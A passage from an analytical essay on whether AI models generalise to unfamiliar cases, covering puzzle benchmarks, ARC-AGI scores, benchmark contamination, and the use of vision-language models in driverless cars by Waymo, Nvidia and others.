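Claude also made a mistake after only about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training because these are scarce on the web. We would expect this pattern if performance depended on training coverage, but they didn't measure how often either puzzle appears.

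In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus took the study as support for the argument about training data that he had been making since 1998. He called it "truly embarrassing" that language models couldn't reliably solve a puzzle that a bright seven-year-old can learn. He conceded that many people also make mistakes when the puzzle has eight discs, but replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably.

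*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the original paper's test measured the ability to write out a long list of moves. A 15-disc solution has 32,767 moves. When asked instead for a short program that would print this solution, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were highly accurate, though the comment calls this test preliminary. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that some of the original puzzles had no solution.

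In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped river crossings with six or more pairs of people and replied that most models had already failed with three pairs. They also found that models usually made their first wrong move early, at around move 40 of 255 in the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, so the models hadn't yet reached their output limit.

A small, constant chance of error on each move can't easily explain the collapse either. Marcus put Claude's accuracy with seven discs at just under 80%. An error rate of 0.2% per move would give about 78% accuracy over the 127 moves needed for seven discs and 60% over the 255 moves needed for eight, but Claude almost always failed with eight. The models may instead have stopped working through every move.

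It is less clear that unfamiliarity was the problem. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is all over the web, and Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the procedure in the prompt didn't help. It should have helped if the models had failed because they didn't know the procedure. The programs don't show generalisation either, since a model could have memorised a program that appears in many textbooks. The study is therefore better evidence that the models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out long procedures by hand than that they couldn't cope with new problems.

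### Puzzles designed to be new

Chollet's ARC puzzles test solvers on unfamiliar problems more directly. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the second version, shows a few coloured grids before and after some transformation. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. A rule might combine several steps or depend on context, so that shapes of one colour move and shapes of another stay put.

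OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions. The solver has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on later levels. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, people can solve all of the games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026.

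Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Both scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model retains during a long game.

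Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. The same model produced the scores on both harnesses, so its training can't explain the gap of 37 percentage points between them. Many of its failures on the standard harness must have come from losing track of what it had already found out, not from an inability to work out an unfamiliar game.

Training on similar tasks could account for some of the rise, and perhaps most of it. Developers can study the published examples and write programs that generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet himself warned. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but doesn't stop developers from training it on similar ones. The companies don't publish enough about their training data for outsiders to tell how much of the rise this explains.

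A specialised version of o3 had matched people on the original ARC puzzles, but the released version solved almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. If o3 had learned a general skill of inferring rules from examples, we might expect more of that skill to carry over. However, people usually design a new test because models have mastered the old one, and they look for tasks that current models fail, so a score near zero at release is partly a result of that selection.

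### Contaminated tests and open problems

Another problem with coding and mathematics tests is that their questions may be in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues found possible evidence of this in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests it was easier, but the models did worse. The 2024 exam had been online for longer, so contamination is a plausible explanation.

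The evidence is stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that companies long used to compare coding models. A model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of tests. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

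Contamination can inflate a model's score, while faulty tests can lower it by rejecting correct repairs. At least 82 of the 500 problems had such tests, so a model that repaired every bug correctly could still lose up to 16 percentage points. A model that remembered the original programmer's repairs could avoid that penalty, because the tests were written to accept those repairs. A skilled model might therefore get only a moderate score, and a very high score might be evidence of memory.

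Testing models on open problems reduces the risk of contamination because nobody has published a solution, or at least none that the people who list the problems know about. In a fixed-budget run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, AI solved two of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The 66 failures are weak evidence for the sceptics, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either, and a larger budget might have produced more solutions. The two successes are more informative because the model couldn't have copied a known answer, though it could have combined familiar methods in a new way, as human mathematicians also do.

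Research involves deciding what to try as well as solving a stated problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

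The questions were new, but the engineering probably consisted of familiar tasks, such as loading data and running experiments. Choosing a convincing experiment seems to have been harder. The study suggests that a model can handle every familiar part of an unfamiliar job and still get the job wrong. It can't show how common such failures are, because it included only two papers and the judges already had their own answers in mind.

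### What survives of the sceptics' claim

The sceptics' modest conclusion, that learned systems are less reliable on unusual inputs than on familiar ones, has held up fairly well. The cipher results show it most clearly because the common and rare versions need the same method, and o1-preview still had the weakness after being trained to reason. The Hanoi and GSM8K results are weaker evidence for it than people claimed. How large the gap in reliability is for the models of autumn 2026 is unclear, since nobody seems to have repeated the early experiments on them.

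Language models have improved quickly on some unusual tasks, which is evidence against the strong conclusion that progress on unusual cases will stall. Accuracy at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word rose from 3% with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 99.9% with o1-preview, released 15 months later. On ARC-AGI-2, models went from solving almost none of the tasks to solving almost all of them in 14 months. Models improved faster on these tests than on questions about obscure facts.

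A sceptic could argue that the tasks are no longer unusual. Once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it, and the original examples no longer measure how models perform on cases nobody expected.

### Practice or generalisation

Developers can make a rare task common in training by producing synthetic data, for example by writing a program that encodes millions of sentences with all 25 shifts of the Caesar cipher. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Both methods take little human effort when a computer can check the result, as it can for ciphers, grid puzzles and much of code and mathematics.

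Such practice widens coverage, and it may also teach methods that work on other kinds of problem. A model that has practised checking its work on algebra might check its work on a cipher too. If so, reinforcement learning on a few thousand kinds of problem could improve performance on many more, and premise 4 of the sceptics' argument would be false. If the model improves only on problems similar to those it practised, premise 4 could be true even though scores keep rising, because developers would be covering the tail one family of problems at a time.

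A rising score on a single published test isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart, but scores on a series of new tests could be, if no model had seen the tests in training. Suppose testers write three families of puzzles that people find equally hard, keep them secret and release one each year. If the best models score 10% on each family when it is new and 80% a year later, practice probably explains the rise. If they score 10% on the first family, 40% on the second and 70% on the third when each is new, the models are getting better at puzzles nobody has prepared them for. The ARC tests can't be used this way because their designers meant each version to be harder for the models of the day.

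A company that trains models could run a more direct experiment by training two copies of the same model and giving only one of them practice at adding in base 9. It could then test both on addition in bases 9 and 11, on the altered Python, and on chess with the knights and bishops swapped. If the practised copy did better only in base 9, the practice would have fixed a single kind of case. If it also did better in base 11 but no better at chess, it would have learned something about number bases. If it did better on every test, that would suggest it had become better at following unfamiliar rules, which is the ability that Marcus said neural networks lack.

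## Whether models trained on the web help cars with rare events

According to the coverage reply, driverless cars struggled because driving logs contain few rare events. If so, a car should do better when it uses a model that has learned about floods, parades and police officers from the web. Waymo, Nvidia and others have built such models.

If these models clearly reduced failures, that would be good evidence that cars had lacked coverage. The coverage reply could still be true if they didn't, because a model trained on examples of floods may be too slow to plan around one or unable to estimate how deep the water is.

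### From a camera image to a path

The models are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, described an early attempt at Waymo to make one drive. They took a small version of Google's Gemini and trained it further on driving logs. EMMA plans in four steps:

1. The model receives images from cameras around the car, along with text that gives the car's recent positions and an instruction such as "turn left".
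2. It writes a rationale, which describes the scene, locates the road users that matter, describes what they are doing, and picks one of 12 broad decisions, such as braking and then keeping a low speed.
3. It writes a path, as a list of coordinates for the next few seconds.
4. Other software converts the path into steering and acceleration.

The coordinates are ordinary text, so that the model can reuse as much as possible of what it learned before it saw any driving.

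Writing out a rationale slows EMMA down. A faster version that left it out produced three plans per second. At that rate, a car going 65 mph travels about 32 feet between plans.

The model's rationale can also sound plausible but be wrong. Hwang and colleagues warned that the rationale isn't guaranteed to match the path the model plans. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the same problem in models that learn by imitating explanations, and adds that they may cite causes that aren't in the scene. Koopman argues that machine learning tends to be overconfident on edge cases, when a car most needs to request help.

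### What the web training added

In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues isolated the effect of pre-training by training the same network twice on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short driving scenes, starting once from Gemini and once from random settings. They measured how far the planned path was from the one the recorded car took. The average error was 0.37 metres from the random start and 0.32 metres from Gemini, which is 14% lower. Adding pre-training on Waymo's own driving data lowered it to 0.29 metres.

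Gemini's pretraining therefore helped with driving. But nuScenes consists mostly of ordinary driving, and a simple network that extrapolates from the car's past motion scored 0.35 metres, so the experiment can't show whether knowledge from the web helps when something strange happens.

Hwang and colleagues gave selected examples of EMMA handling strange events. It planned a lane change around a ladder on a freeway and slowed down for a squirrel, although nobody had trained it to detect squirrels. The squirrel example is what we would expect if the coverage reply is right, but a few selected successes don't show how often EMMA succeeds.

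On Waymo's much larger internal dataset, training the model to write a rationale improved its planning by 6.7%. Naming the important objects and the broad decision accounted for most of the gain, while describing the scene contributed nothing. The model planned about as well when it wrote the path first and the rationale afterwards. A rationale written afterwards can't have guided the path, so the benefit presumably came from learning to explain driving decisions rather than from writing the rationale first. If so, a car could use the path without waiting for the explanation.

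### A collection of rare scenes

Waymo has since released *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for testing models on unusual driving situations. Its 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, show such things as debris, animals, flooded roads, cyclists losing control and uniformed people directing traffic.

They selected scenes using written rules for each category, and also used Gemini to search for particular rare objects. From 6.39 million miles of driving, the automatic selection kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left 0.03% of the total.

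That figure covers all the categories together. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week would encounter hundreds of such scenes in that time, so they are rare for a driver but not for Waymo. Because people wrote most of the selection rules in advance, the collection would usually miss kinds of events that nobody had thought of. It is a better test of uncommon driving than of the rarest events.

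Xu and colleagues also changed the scoring, because measuring distance from the recorded driver's path gives a large error to a model that safely passes debris on the right when the driver passed it on the left. They asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each critical moment from 0 to 10, taking off points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A model's path that stays close to a rated path gets the same score. At higher speeds, for example, it must be within one metre sideways and four metres lengthwise after three seconds. Outside that range the score falls steeply, but never below 4.

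Across 19 entries, the rating score agreed only loosely with the distance error. One entry had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower rating score than most.

| System | Built on a language model? | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.74 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.72 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 |

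The top system in this table is built on a language model, but UniPlan, which doesn't use one, beat the other two systems that do. This suggests that web knowledge is not decisive in rare scenes. The systems also differ in their driving data and training methods. Poutine's reinforcement learning used the rating score itself as the reward, while AutoVLA's used the distance error, so part of Poutine's lead may come from training on the measure used in the test.

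These clips are recordings, so the other road users do the same thing whatever the model plans. Xu and colleagues chose recordings because realistically simulating cameras and other sensors costs too much.

### When other cars react

Tests on recorded drives can be misleading. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, an open driving model they had not built. When they removed the camera image, the model's error on nuScenes rose by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. The model could evidently predict most recorded paths from the car's own speed and past motion.

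They then tested the model in a simulator that stages dangerous situations and responds to what the car does. Removing the image there cut the safety score by 14.6%. In one scene, the model slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had the image but kept driving towards the vehicle without it.

Impromptu-VLA collided in 77% of the simulated scenes even with clear images, although its error on the nuScenes recordings was about the same as EMMA's. EMMA might do better in the simulator, but its small error on recordings is not evidence that it would.

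Some of the simulator's scores are odd. Greatly reducing the image's resolution lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did, and one way of scrambling the image raised the score by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the scrambled scenes looked more complicated and made the model drive more cautiously. They tested only one small model, so their results are more useful for deciding how to test such systems than for judging how good the best ones are.

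Nvidia's results for Alpamayo-R1 cover recordings, simulation and real roads. This model writes a short chain of causes and decisions, such as slowing because a particular vehicle is cutting in, and a separate component then generates the path. Nvidia compared it with a baseline that plans a path without reasoning:

- **On recorded data**, it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases.
- **In simulation**, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.
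- **On real roads**, it produced a plan in 99 milliseconds, or about nine feet of travel at 65 mph, and Nvidia reports that it drove successfully in a city.

The road tests show that a model can write out some reasoning and still keep up with traffic, which partly answers the objection about delay. But a successful test drive provides little evidence about rare failures. The comparison also measures the value of reasoning rather than web knowledge, and a model without web training might benefit from learning to explain its decisions too.

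The gains in simulation are useful but small compared with what driving requires. The next "nine" of reliability, in Karpathy's terms, requires a tenfold reduction in failures, which would take eight successive reductions of 25%.

### Making rare scenes to order

Web-trained models can also help before a car reaches the road by creating scenes for it to practise on. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a world model, which represents a scene and predicts how it will develop. Engineers can use a text prompt to change the weather or time of day in a real scene, and can specify what the other road users and traffic lights do. The system then generates matching camera and lidar data.

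Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says that replaying recordings is insufficient because the surrounding traffic does not react to what the car does. In Waymo's simulator, other vehicles respond when the car brakes or swerves, so the car can learn by reinforcement from situations that would be dangerous to stage.

Accelerated testing makes known dangers more frequent, but a generator can also produce combinations that no car has recorded. If it has learned from the web what heavy snow looks like, it might add snow to a street where Waymo has driven only in the sun. The driving system could then practice in conditions learned from the web without needing a language model to run in the car.

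Training cars on generated scenes would help only if the scenes were accurate in the respects that matter. A generated police officer could look realistic but make gestures that real officers don't use, and a car trained on those gestures would learn the wrong response. A person or program also has to choose which scenes to generate. Waymo says its simulations reveal some rare events before its cars meet them, but it doesn't say how many failures this has prevented.

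The web also contains real footage of strange traffic. AutoTrader.ca's *Edge Cases Are the Final Frontier for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes a University of Waterloo collection of about a thousand driving videos, many of them crowd-sourced. Some show cars with a sofa tied loosely to the roof. A vision-language model suggests labels, and the researchers check them. The collection is tiny compared with the text on the web, and few of the videos are likely to show what a careful driver should have done.

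### The argument over a shortcut

Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every rare event fails because "the long tail is so darn long". A 16-year-old who has just finished driver's education has seen very little but can reason about a new situation. Olson says a car that understands how people behave needs far less data than one that relies on memorised examples, which needs hundreds of millions of miles.

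Olson thinks that general-purpose vision software already copes fairly well with strange objects, such as a disco ball being carried down the street, and that strange behaviour is harder because the car has to work out what people are doing. This fits Waymo's record, in which several cars detected the problem and then responded wrongly. But the interview contains no measurements of how well reasoning works in May Mobility's cars. The comparison with a teenager is also generous, since she has spent 16 years learning about people and objects before her first lesson. People disagree about whether training on the web can replace that experience.

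Waymo agrees that such models help with reasoning, but says they are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness to drive on their own. Its design therefore has a fast part that combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, and a slow part that supplies hints about what a scene means. The slow part is a vision-language model trained with Gemini. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but a hint can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. A separate system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

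Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, argued against relying on better AI alone in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car can't refresh the page after a mistake. Purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, had not met Waymo's safety standard at the scale at which the company operates. Axios pointed out that the argument also favours Waymo, with its 15 years of testing, over newer rivals such as Wayve and Waabi. Waymo published no comparison that would let outsiders check the argument.

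A checking system may catch a path that would hit something, but it may miss a misunderstanding, such as mistaking a rolling roadblock for slow traffic, because overtaking slow traffic is normally safe and legal.

Koopman's doubts are about what happens after a failure. He cites a Wired report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that the cause may be end-to-end learning, which produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering but makes it hard to work out which new data would correct a fault. If he is right, a network trained on web data could handle new situations well and still be hard to correct. His guess may not apply to Waymo, which trains the parts of its system together but says it avoids a purely end-to-end design.

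### What the road record can show

The measured gains from these models all come from tests on recordings and in simulations. Nobody seems to have published how many failures on the road a web-trained model has prevented, and no independent group seems to have tested the one in Waymo's cars.

Waymo had described the design by December 2025, before its cars drove into the San Antonio flood and between the cones. In August 2026, three months after a car had misjudged an intersection where police were directing traffic, Waymo gave an officer's hand signals at a crash site as an example of what the model helps with. The failures of 2026 don't show that the model is useless, because any cases in which a hint worked would be missing from the recalls. But knowing about a hazard isn't always enough. The car in San Antonio had already detected the water, so a hint that the road was flooded would have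 added little unless it also changed the decision.

Waymo's falling crash rate doesn't show whether the model helps either, since the fall has several possible causes. A convincing comparison would randomly assign cars in the same cities and months to two versions of the software, one with the model's hints switched off. It would count specific failures, such as entering a closed lane or disobeying an officer. It would also count requests for remote assistance and needless stops, because a car that stopped for every puzzling scene would make few dangerous mistakes but be of little use.

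Such a trial would be slow. If the hints halve a type of failure, the trial would need about 45 failures in cars without hints and 23 in cars with them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Waymo reported 11 entries into closed freeway lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November 2026. If half the fleet ran without hints and failed at that rate, the trial would take about 11 months to record 45 entries, or longer if several entries at one closure counted as a single event.

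Even a clear improvement wouldn't prove that web knowledge caused it, since adding the model also adds a larger network. To test the coverage reply, Waymo would have to repeat Hwang and colleagues' comparison on the road, using two networks of the same size trained on the same driving data, only one of which had also learned from the web. Waymo could run both in the background, with neither controlling the car, and ask people to judge the moments when their plans differed. That would give an answer much sooner, though it wouldn't show how many of the bad plans would have ended in a failure.
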